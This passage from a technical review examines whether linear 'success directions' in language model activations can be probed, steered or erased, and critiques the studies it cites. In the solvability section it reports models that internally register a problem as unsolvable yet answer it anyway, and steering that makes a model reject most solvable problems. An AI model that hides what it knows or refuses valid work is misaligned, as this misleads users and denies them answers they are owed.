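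Two data points prove very little. Refusal also differs from medical reasoning because the first token can determine whether the model refuses, whereas a medical answer depends on a long piece of working. A high ratio is also weak evidence that a direction will steer well, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have an expected ratio of about 0.9998, and nobody expects random directions to steer well. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the average they are compared with includes the overthinking direction but not the refusal direction. When Liu included refusal in the average, the ratios became 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal.

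The ratio also fits poorly with the steering results. A ratio of 0.119 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, so the matched directions point nearly the same way as the shared one. Yet at the same layer and strength, steering along the shared direction reduced performance by 12.1 points, while steering along the matched directions reduced it by 0.2. Liu does not explain the difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, the overthinking direction has a similar ratio (0.152), but steering along the shared direction did no harm, with changes of +0.5 and +0.8 points. If the overlap makes steering harmful, performance should have dropped in Qwen too.

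### Erasing the direction

Erasure is a more direct test. Researchers usually take a substantial drop in performance as evidence that the model was using what they removed, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

Liu's abstract names the method as LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023): no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation. To erase a label, then, it is enough to make the averages equal. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

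r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

However, Liu says in a footnote that the full LEACE method "remains untested". The experiment used a simpler projection,

h′ = h − (d·h)d

where d is the difference of means scaled to length 1. This also makes the averages equal, but it can change the activations much more than it needs to. Suppose correct attempts average 11 along d and failures average 9. The projection sets every activation to 0 along d, a change of about 10. If variation along d is unrelated to variation in other directions, LEACE would set them all to the average of 10, a change of about 1.

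Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, from 67.1 to 63.5 percent (p = 0.01). With the direction erased, 177 answers changed from right to wrong and 131 from wrong to right. Liu also erased ten random directions on 300 of the questions, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average.

Taken at face value, this is evidence against the view that the direction predicts success but plays no part in it. It does not establish entanglement, because, as Liu acknowledges, the direction might itself be a necessary part of correct reasoning rather than merely overlap with one. In that case, as with DiffuCoder, removing the direction could harm performance even if adding more of it didn't help.

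*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar pattern for questions about cause and effect. Erasing a direction affected how a model internally compared paired prompts, but steering the model along it did not reliably change its yes-or-no answers.

### Could the loss be general damage?

The random erasures are a weak control for general damage. On the same 300 questions, erasing the overthinking direction lowered the score by 3.9 points, more than erasing any of the ten random directions did. But even if the overthinking direction were no different from the random ones, erasing it would cause the largest drop of the eleven about 9 percent of the time.

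Erasing a random direction probably also changed the activations much less than erasing the difference of means. A random direction typically contains about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation very little. The difference of means may contain far more, especially since the projection removes the average component along that direction as well as the variation around it. Liu's random directions therefore don't show what an equally large but unrelated change would do.

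In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a better control, erasing random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction. This did almost no harm in Jiang's experiments, which were mostly on small models trained to track things like nested brackets. The result gives some reason to doubt that general damage explains the loss Liu found, but Liu did not run this control on Llama.

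Liu also tried a second projection, which adjusts d for how the activations vary within each group. Performance fell by 2.1 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Liu suggests that the adjustment partly separates the overthinking signal from the task. But the adjusted direction has a cosine of 0.86 with d, so erasing it leaves about half of the difference between the averages (√(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.51). The loss may be smaller only because the projection erased less of the signal.

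It is also unclear how much information the main projection removed. In a related test, Liu removed three failure directions computed on one half of the data, and a probe still classified failures in the other half about as well as before. Jiang found that a newly trained probe recovers its accuracy after a single direction is removed. Cho and colleagues judge erasure by whether a probe's accuracy falls to chance. That check would have been a useful addition to Liu's measure of the model's answers.

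A fairer test would erase the overthinking signal while preserving the information the model uses for the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) discusses SPLINCE, a method that makes one label unreadable to linear classifiers but preserves the relationship between the activations and a second label, which here could be the correct answer to the medical question. If accuracy held up after this erasure, the signal would be separable from the task computation. If accuracy still fell more than it does after matched random erasures, that would be good evidence that the model needs the signal itself.

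### Overlapping features

Some entanglement is to be expected in theory because models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They can't all be at right angles to one another, so steering one must affect another. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, a push of length 1 along the first moves the activation by 0.5 along the second.

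But superposition should also affect refusal and truthfulness, and steering can work for both. For superposition to explain Liu's results, the success feature would have to overlap with the task computation more than the refusal and truthfulness features overlap with the computations that steering them might disturb. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

The overlap might also come from the data. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up features that happen to occur alongside the target. Choosing the examples more carefully could then yield a cleaner direction, but it would not help if the model itself used one direction for both the signal and the task computation.

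Two directions can affect each other even if they are perpendicular. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B. Removing either one from the activations weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Liu cites this as a proof, but it is an experimental result. When Wollschläger and colleagues searched specifically for refusal directions that don't affect each other, they found several. A similar search might find a success direction that doesn't affect the task computation.

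### Concepts that no linear push can reach

Liu also suggests that success may be a concept that no linear push can reach, drawing on Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. Billa applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and checks whether this already gives the right next token, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Billa also trains a small non-linear network to adjust the activation first. There are three possible outcomes:

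- If even the network can't recover the token, the model has not yet represented the concept at that layer, and no steering method can work there.
- If only the network can, the information is present but steering along the difference of means fails. A non-linear method might still work.
- If the output step alone gives the right token, steering along the difference of means works.

Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the score from the output step predicted the effect of steering with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The accuracy of an ordinary probe was a poor guide to where steering would work, since it was above 93 percent at every layer, including the early layers, where steering had no effect.

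Liu describes Billa's framework as showing that some concepts are "provably beyond any linear intervention's reach". But Billa offers an empirical pattern, not a proof, and tested it on prompts with a single correct next token. Success at a medical question has no such token, so Liu used a different score, the accuracy of classifying attempts by their position along the overthinking direction. This score doesn't involve the output step. The overthinking direction scored 58.6 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the probe. This shows that the probe's direction separates the attempts better, but not that linear interventions can't affect success.

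Liu also checked which tokens the overthinking direction promotes and found unrelated ones such as "Knight". This result fits Billa's second case better. But a direction could help without promoting words about correctness. In COMPASS, correct answers tended to begin with "To", which has no obvious connection to correctness.

Billa's results also raise the possibility that Liu steered at too early a layer. In the models Billa tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, the output step recovered almost nothing in the first 70 to 80 percent of the layers. On the medical questions, Liu steered Llama only between layers 11 and 19 of 32, whereas COMPASS steers the same model at layer 32. This is only a possibility, because steering middle layers can work for some behaviours, including refusal, Liu's steering did change answers, and the 29 configurations did not test whether steering later would help.

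Liu's own best result suggests that any entanglement is partial. A small non-linear network, trained to move the activations of overthinking attempts toward the average activation of correct ones, raised accuracy from 66.8 to 69.7 percent (p = 0.025). Unlike a fixed vector, the network can apply a different correction to each activation. The gain needs replication because an unsteered run in another of Liu's experiments, which handled the prompt slightly differently, reached 68.9 percent.

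### Declining to answer

The signal is still useful if the model is allowed to decline some questions. Liu trained a probe at layer 21 to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts, read it after the model had finished answering, and withheld the answers with the lowest scores. The probe's AUROC was 0.716 on held-out attempts at the training questions and 0.610 on the test questions, a drop Liu attributes mainly to the change in temperature. The best of five simple uncertainty measures, such as how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, reached 0.569.

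When the model answered only the 60 percent of test questions with the highest scores, its accuracy was 72.3 percent, 5.5 points higher than when it answered everything. This is an inefficient way to avoid errors, because roughly 298 of the 509 or so withheld answers would have been right and 211 wrong.

Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The probe doesn't change the answer. It can also be used to choose among several attempts at the same question. With three attempts, picking the highest-scoring one gave 70.6 percent accuracy, compared with 69.2 percent for a majority vote, a difference that could easily be chance. With ten attempts, the majority vote was more accurate, at 72.7 percent compared with 70.7 percent.

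## The view that the signal tracks something other than competence

A success direction may encode some other property that usually goes along with success, such as how settled the model is on an answer or what kind of task it has been given. The debate over entanglement leaves out this possibility by assuming that there is a success signal to separate from the rest of the computation. If the direction does encode another property, a probe would still predict success well in ordinary tests, but steering would change that property and improve performance only where more of it helped.

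### Answer concentration and answer share

The most developed version of this view is the Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis, which Yu and colleagues proposed in September 2026. A model can reach the same answer through many different responses. They call the set of all responses that give an answer its answer basin, and the total probability of those responses the basin's mass. The mass m(a) is therefore the share of runs in which the model would give answer a. The concentration of the answers is

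C = Σₐ m(a)²

which is also the chance that two separate runs give the same answer.

The activation before an answer should then reflect C, and the activation after the answer should reflect that answer's mass. Each quantity is meant to have a single direction that is the same across questions and does not depend on which answer is right.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney in 70 percent of runs, Canberra in 20 percent and Melbourne in 10 percent. Suppose also that, when asked for the capital of Canada, it answers Ottawa in 50 percent of runs, Toronto in 30 percent and Montreal in 20 percent. The concentration C is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 for the Australian question and 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 for the Canadian one, but the model is right 20 percent of the time about Australia and 50 percent of the time about Canada. At the end of the prompt, a direction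 that tracked competence would therefore score the Canadian question higher, while one that tracked concentration would score the Australian question higher. After an answer to the Australian question, a competence direction would score Canberra above Sydney, and a mass direction would do the reverse.

A confidently held wrong answer, such as Sydney, separates the two accounts, but most success probes aren't tested on such answers. For example, Liu compared correct and wrong attempts at questions the model got right at least six times out of ten. Every wrong answer had less mass than the right one, so a probe that tracked only mass could have done just as well.

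### What the probes follow

Yu and colleagues first trained probes to predict C from the activation at the end of the prompt. They used four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions per probe. For GSM8K, they estimated C from 64 runs per problem. On 200 new problems, the probes ordered pairs of problems correctly 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were correct 63 to 74 percent of the time on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions.

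So concentration can be decoded before the answer, but success probes may be detecting something else. One could test this by taking questions on which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer and checking whether a success probe scores them high or low. Yu and colleagues report no such test at the end of the prompt, where Sanyal and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues took their readings.

Their tests on finished answers do distinguish between the accounts. They trained correctness probes on two sets of answer pairs. The correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the aligned set, and much less in the conflict set. In both sets, the correct answer was labeled positive. They then used each probe to choose answers to new questions from BBQ, SafetyBench and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. As a baseline, they picked the answer to which the model gave the highest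 probability per token. For all four models on all three datasets, the aligned probe did better than this baseline and the conflict probe did worse.

This is good evidence that mass is a strong feature of the activations, and that a correctness probe will use it if the training data allow. But it doesn't rule out other information about correctness in the activations. In the conflict set, low mass correlates with correctness, so a probe can fit the labels by scoring unlikely answers higher, even if a weaker signal of correctness is also present.

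A second experiment on GSM8K suggests that such a signal exists. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 worked solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the aligned training pairs, the correct answer appeared in an average of 108 of the 128 solutions and the wrong one in an average of one. In the conflict pairs, the correct answer averaged 26 and the wrong one 102. Each probe then picked one solution to each of 188 new problems. The aligned probe picked a correct solution for 78.7 percent of the problems and the conflict probe for 70.7 percent, a difference of 15 problems. A probe that had learned only to prefer rare answers should have done much worse, because the rare answers are wrong on problems the model usually solves. The result is hard to interpret precisely because some problems may have had no wrong solutions to pick.

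Yu and colleagues also trained probes using only pairs of wrong answers to the same question, to predict which answer had more mass. The table shows the percentage of new questions for which these probes chose the correct answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
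| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

This is the most striking result in the paper, because the probes were never trained to recognize correct answers. The natural explanation is that they pick the answer the model favors, which is usually right. But the baseline is weak, because the model scores each answer's text without the alternatives present. Yu and colleagues measured mass differently, by listing the options under letters, trying every order and averaging the model's preference for each option. They do not report the accuracy of those preferences, which would have been a better baseline. A wrong answer with more mass may also tend to be closer to the truth, in which case a probe could learn something about correctness even from pairs of wrong answers.

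### Steering toward the answer the model already favors

For steering, Yu and colleagues add a further hypothesis, that a push along the mass direction helps whichever answer was already ahead. If G(a) is the change in the logarithm of an answer's mass, the push changes the balance between answers a and b as follows:

log [m′(a) / m′(b)] = log [m(a) / m(b)] + G(a) − G(b)

Here m′ is the mass after steering. The hypothesis is that G(a) > G(b) whenever m(a) > m(b). In the Australian example, Sydney leads Canberra by 3.5 to 1. A push that widened the lead to 5 to 1 would make the model less likely to answer correctly. The same push would help with Canada, where Ottawa is already ahead.

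They tested this on Gemma-3-4B with BBQ and SafetyBench. The vector was the average activation on correct answers minus the average on wrong ones, and they added it from the word "Answer:" onward. Adding it favored whichever answer already had more probability, whether that answer was correct or wrong.

This result has some limits. Yu and colleagues measured the change in each answer's log-probability rather than in accuracy, and they tested only one model. They also fitted the vector only on questions where the correct answer had more mass, so it pointed toward high mass as much as toward correctness. Vectors fitted on conflict questions pointed nearly the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection, but they report no steering with those vectors. They also do not compare the push with one in a random direction, which would show whether the effect is specific to this vector.

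The hypothesis would explain some null results. If a push always favors the model's most probable answer, it never changes which answer that is, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would be exactly as accurate as before. This fits what Sanyal and colleagues found, although their push may have been too weak. But the hypothesis can't account for the large gains from COMPASS on GSM8K. Raising the probability of answers the model already gave could not have produced those gains, so COMPASS must do something else, such as changing how the model works out its answer.

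Inference-Time Intervention also gives some evidence against the hypothesis. On TruthfulQA, the answer a model rates most likely is often a popular misconception. If the hypothesis were right, a vector from false to true answers should point at least partly toward answers with less mass, and should lower accuracy on questions where the model already rates the right answer most likely. But the directions that Li, Patel and colleagues fitted on TruthfulQA slightly raised accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model already rated the right answer most likely for most questions. They did not measure the mass of any answer, but a gain is what one would expect if the vector carried some information about truth itself.

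### A direction for following instructions

An earlier study found a different candidate for the hidden property. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, first released in 2024, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will obey a simple instruction. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction that a program can check:

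- include certain keywords
- avoid certain keywords
- use a word a minimum number of times
- include a minimum number of placeholders such as "[name]"
- end with a given sentence

They trained linear probes on four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The probes used the activation at the end of the prompt to predict compliance on new tasks, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88. The AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 on a type of instruction not in the training data. Training on 23 types instead of five did not help.

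Heo and colleagues conclude that there is no general direction for following instructions. Their success rates suggest the stronger conclusion that the probes may have done little more than recognize the type of instruction. Llama-2-7B included the required keywords 79 percent of the time but avoided the forbidden ones only 19 percent of the time. A predictor that used only the type of instruction, and ranked the five types by success rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for this model, compared with the probe's 0.77. For Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, it would have 0.85, 0.79 and 0.91, compared with the probes' 0.83, 0.74 and 0.88. This explanation assumes that each probe was trained on all five types together, as the description of the experiment suggests. It would also explain why the probes failed on new types.

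Steering along the direction did raise compliance a little. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed.

| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The quality of the responses, as judged by GPT-4, did not drop. But Heo and colleagues trained the steering probe on the same prompts they tested it on. They say training on 70 percent of the prompts and testing on the rest gave similar but slightly worse results. Reversing the push lowered compliance to 54 percent for Mistral-7B and 60 percent for Phi-3-mini, only 2 or 3 points lower than with a random push.

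To find out what the direction represents, they changed 20 of the prompts in three ways. They swapped in a more familiar task, made the instruction easier, or reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. When they compared the resulting shifts in the activations with the direction, rewording gave the closest match, so they argue that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty. It would then differ from the difficulty directions that Lugoloobi and Russell found in mathematics. The evidence is thin, though, because all 20 prompts used the forbidden-keyword instruction and they tested only the two Llama models.

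### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

Later studies have often replaced the single label of success with narrower ones. Park, Pyun and Jo, for example, trained one probe to predict the right answer to a multiple-choice question and another to predict the answer the model would choose, and traced errors to disagreement between the two. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) applied the same idea to mathematics problems that have no solution.

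Solvability in this sense is a property of the problem. It differs from the "solvability belief" of Sanyal and colleagues, which concerns whether a particular model will succeed. A model can succeed on an unsolvable problem only by saying that it can't be solved.

The researchers used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. For each of seven models, they trained a knowledge probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a verbalization probe to predict whether the response treated it as solvable. AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probes and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probes. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, so the directions overlap but are clearly different.

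One problem asks how many license plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170. The knowledge probe's score was 0.72, on the unsolvable side, while the verbalization probe's was −2.59, well on the solvable side. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a similar gap between noticing and reporting in recent commercial models.

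Xiros and colleagues also told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable. For Gemma-4-31B, this flipped the verbalization probe's prediction alone in 55 percent of cases and the knowledge probe's alone in 8 percent. They take this to mean that the hint changes what the model says rather than what it knows. But some of the difference comes from training both probes on responses to several prompts. A problem's true solvability is the same under every prompt, so the knowledge probe had to learn to ignore the prompt, while the verbalization probe's labels changed with it.

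Any effect of steering along these directions depends on the model. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the verbalization direction, or along a combination of both directions, made the model declare more unsolvable problems unsolvable. But at high strengths, the model also rejected 60 to 80 percent of the solvable ones, compared with 1 percent without steering. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem removed most of these false rejections. Without this restriction, steering therefore mainly changed what the model was inclined to say. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined to answer.

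### Steering toward "expert"

A success direction might also reflect the role a model has been given. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six properties that they call functional metacognitive states, including self-assessed capability. To find the direction for self-assessed capability, they put one of two descriptions before the same mathematics problem, "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience" or "You are a small model that often makes mistakes". They labeled each example by its description, not by whether the model solved the problem.

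In the larger Qwen models, probes distinguished the two prompts perfectly. This is weak evidence about self-assessment, because the prompts contain different words and a probe could be detecting only those.

Steering Qwen3-14B along this direction toward "expert" raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 38 to 44 percent, but the test had only 16 problems, so this is a gain of one correct answer, from 6 to 7. The same steering lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 88 to 81 percent, a loss of one. The paper's headline result for Qwen3-14B is a rise from 25 to 44 percent, which compares steering toward "expert" with steering toward "small model", where the model got 4 problems right.

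Another direction came from prompts that asked for an immediate answer or for careful working. Pushing Qwen3-30B toward the immediate answer cut its average response from 686 to 491 words. Accuracy rose from 81 to 88 percent, which is again a difference of one problem. The change in length is large enough to take seriously, but 16 problems are too few to support any claim about accuracy. A similar experiment with several hundred problems would be worth running, because a clear gain in accuracy would mean that a useful direction need not come from a model's successes and failures.

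### Whether concentration is part of competence

A defender of success directions can accept much of this evidence and still say that answer concentration is part of competence. Someone who knows how to solve a problem will get the same answer each time, unlike someone who is guessing. On Liu's medical questions, a majority vote was more accurate with ten attempts than with three, so a model's most frequent answer is evidence of which answer is correct.

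Yu and colleagues note that C is the average mass of the answer a model gives. If the model is calibrated, so that answers with 70 percent of the mass are right 70 percent of the time, for example, then C is also the model's chance of success. For a calibrated model, a probe that measures concentration therefore also measures competence, at least on average over many questions. The two differ only on questions like the Australian one, where the model is sure and wrong. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such questions are.

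This defense works better for prediction than for steering. Suppose a calibrated model splits its answers 70, 20 and 10 percent on each of a large set of questions. Its chance of success is 0.54. If a push changes the shares to 90, 7 and 3 percent, C rises to about 0.82. But the push doesn't change which answers are right, so the real success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.65. The model does better but is now overconfident. Pushing harder cannot raise the success rate above 0.70, which the model could reach without steering by always giving its most common answer.

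## Whether the best direction for reading is the best direction for pushing

When steering along a success direction fails, the model may not be using the signal, or the experimenter may have pushed along the wrong vector. Inference-Time Intervention gave an early reason to take the second possibility seriously, because it worked much better with the difference of means than with the probe's weights.

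A probe's weights only have to separate two groups of activations, whereas pushing an activation from one group has to make later layers process it like an activation from the other.

### Why the two directions differ

Suppose the activations on successes and on failures vary around their own averages in the same way, with covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much each number in the activation varies within a group and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. Let Δμ be the difference between the two averages, or the difference-of-means direction.

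A probe with weights w gives the two groups average scores that differ by w·Δμ. Within each group, the variance of the scores is wᵀΣw. The best linear probe makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread, so it maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives Σw = cΔμ for some number c. Since c affects only the length of w, the best probe points along

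w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying Δμ by Σ⁻¹ discounts variation that successes and failures share, because that variation is noise to a probe. The result points the same way as Δμ if the noise is equal in every direction, but it usually points in a different direction.

An invented example with two numbers shows how far apart the directions can be. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they rise and fall together. Successes average 1 higher on the first number and 0.5 higher on the second, so Δμ = (1, 0.5). Then

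Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1 − 0.9 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.19 = (0.55, −0.40) / 0.19

The best probe gives the second number a negative weight, even though that number is higher on successes. The second number is useful mostly as a measure of the shared noise, so subtracting some of it from the first number leaves a cleaner signal. If the activations are normally distributed, the probe has an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for Δμ.

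Steering along Δμ can move the average failure exactly onto the average success. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the probe's score, but it adds (0.81, −0.59), which moves the second number away from the successes. It also creates an unusual activation. The first number minus the second is on average 0.5 higher on successes than on failures, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The push raises this difference by 1.40, so an average failure would end up two standard deviations beyond the average success.

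The cosine between the two directions is 0.46, so less than half of a push along the probe's direction goes along Δμ. We can't tell from this alone which direction is better for steering. The effect of a small push v is approximately g·v, where g is the direction in which the model's output changes fastest. If g lies along Δμ, a push along the probe's direction has 46 percent of the effect of an equally long push along Δμ. If later layers compute something like the best probe, g lies along the probe's direction and the reverse is true. Billa makes a related argument that, because the output step is roughly linear, the effect of adding a vector depends on what that step produces from the vector itself, not on how well the vector separates the examples.

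### Probing and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured which direction works better for each purpose. They also tested directions in between, using the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the covariance Σ matters. When λ is very large, the direction is almost exactly Δμ. Smaller values adjust more for shared noise. λ must be above zero anyway, because there were fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse. λ is measured in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

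The experiments tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness data were TruthfulQA answers labeled as true or false, and the sentiment data were positive and negative Yelp reviews. The effect of steering was measured by how much it favored the true answer over the most likely false one, or positive words over negative ones.

A direction could look better for steering just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at strengths that had equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. For Llama and Qwen, they matched every direction to the change caused by a push along Δμ that was 10 percent as long as the activation.

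Probing worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all three models and for both concepts, the best λ was higher for steering than for probing. Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and depth.

A simple formula predicts much of the steering result. It assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ has any effect:

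S(λ) / S(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

S is the steering effect and a is the strength at which a direction reaches the limit of its budget. Near the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ. For example, with a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as strong, the predicted effect is 0.38 times that of Δμ. The table compares predictions with measurements.

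| Concept | Model | λ = τ, predicted | λ = τ, measured | λ = 10τ, predicted | λ = 10τ, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.27 |

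Across the whole family, the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 to 1.00. These correlations slightly overstate the formula's accuracy, since the predicted and measured curves must both equal 1 at Δμ. The formula works well for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, but it underestimates every effect in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that neither predicts the concept nor steers toward it. The difference of means can also contain noise, and the best direction for steering sometimes lay between the two ends.

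The results for sentiment depended on the choice of text. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, but the researchers steered on a prompt containing only the first 24 words and a short added phrase. When they used the same prompt for both, the steering effect at λ = τ fell from 76–100 percent of the effect of Δμ to 22–54 percent. For truthfulness in Gemma, using the same text instead raised the relative effect at λ = τ to 1.3 times that of Δμ, mainly because Δμ became much weaker. In all six cases, the best λ for steering was still larger than the best λ for probing.

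A poor choice of direction doesn't fully explain why Sanyal and colleagues found no effect, so there must be another explanation, such as a push that was too weak. They pushed along a probe's weights, which was probably not the best direction, but a poor direction should weaken the effect rather than eliminate it. In Llama, the direction near the best probe had about a fifth as much effect on truthfulness as Δμ. If that ratio carried over to accuracy, and Δμ could produce the 17-point gain of COMPASS on GSM8K, the probe's direction should still have added 3 or 4 points, far more than any change Sanyal and colleagues saw.

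The probe's score would not have revealed either problem. *RAPTOR* (2026) set the strength of each push to bring a probe's probability to about 0.9999, and almost always reached it. It used a separate model to judge the text, because such a high probability doesn't guarantee good output.

The use of a probe's weights as the direction is a less plausible explanation for the other null results. Liu and Kirin tried both probe weights and differences of means, and Miglani and colleagues used a difference of means. All three kinds of direction failed in ChainSearch, including the one optimized for its effect on the answer.

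Sadeghi and Becker also studied a concept much closer to success. They had each model answer 4,000 factual questions six times, and allowed it to reply "I don't know". They then trained a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether any of the six answers would be correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. The choice of direction mattered less here. When they pushed toward "unknown" and counted how many uncertain wrong answers became "I don't know", the probe's direction had 73 to 100 percent of the effect of Δμ.

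This push raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 points where the model seldom repeated its wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points where it repeated that answer in at least four of five further attempts. The push rarely produced correct answers. Where one of the other attempts had been right, it corrected 3 to 11 percent of the errors, compared with 6 to 9 percent for a random push. Sadeghi and Becker didn't push toward "known", which would have been the closest match to the other experiments. The model had also declined to answer most questions in the "unknown" group, so the direction may represent declining more than failing.

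### Whether the signal is too weak

Even the difference of means may be a bad direction if successes and failures overlap too much. Researchers measure the overlap with the discriminability index, d′, which is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group along the line between them. For normal distributions,

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the two-number example, d′ is 0.85 along Δμ, which gives the AUROC of 0.73.

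Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether d′ predicts how well steering works. They computed difference-of-means directions for 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, and steered Llama-2-7B. Steering favored the intended answer on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers these findings at greater length and compares d′ with other measures of separation.

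*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the comparison to six models and 38 datasets. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance within the groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The researchers also made artificial activations with a known true direction. In these, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated direction matched the true one. Low separation may therefore mean that the estimated direction is inaccurate, even if the model does use a direction for that behavior. The evidence from real models is only correlational.

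These measures depend on the spread within each group. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors between the raw size of the difference and the quality of steering. This is compatible with the other results because a larger difference can have a lower d′. A difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a d′ of 0.5, while a difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 2.

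In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues found that d′ also identified the best layer for steering Gemma-2-9B on five datasets. This is compatible with Billa's finding that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where steering works, because a probe can use any direction, while d′ here measures separation only along the difference of means (Δμ). Sadeghi and Becker report AUROCs above 0.95 for the best probe and as low as 0.60 for Δμ at the same layer. A success probe's AUROC is therefore a poor substitute for d′ along the vector used for steering.

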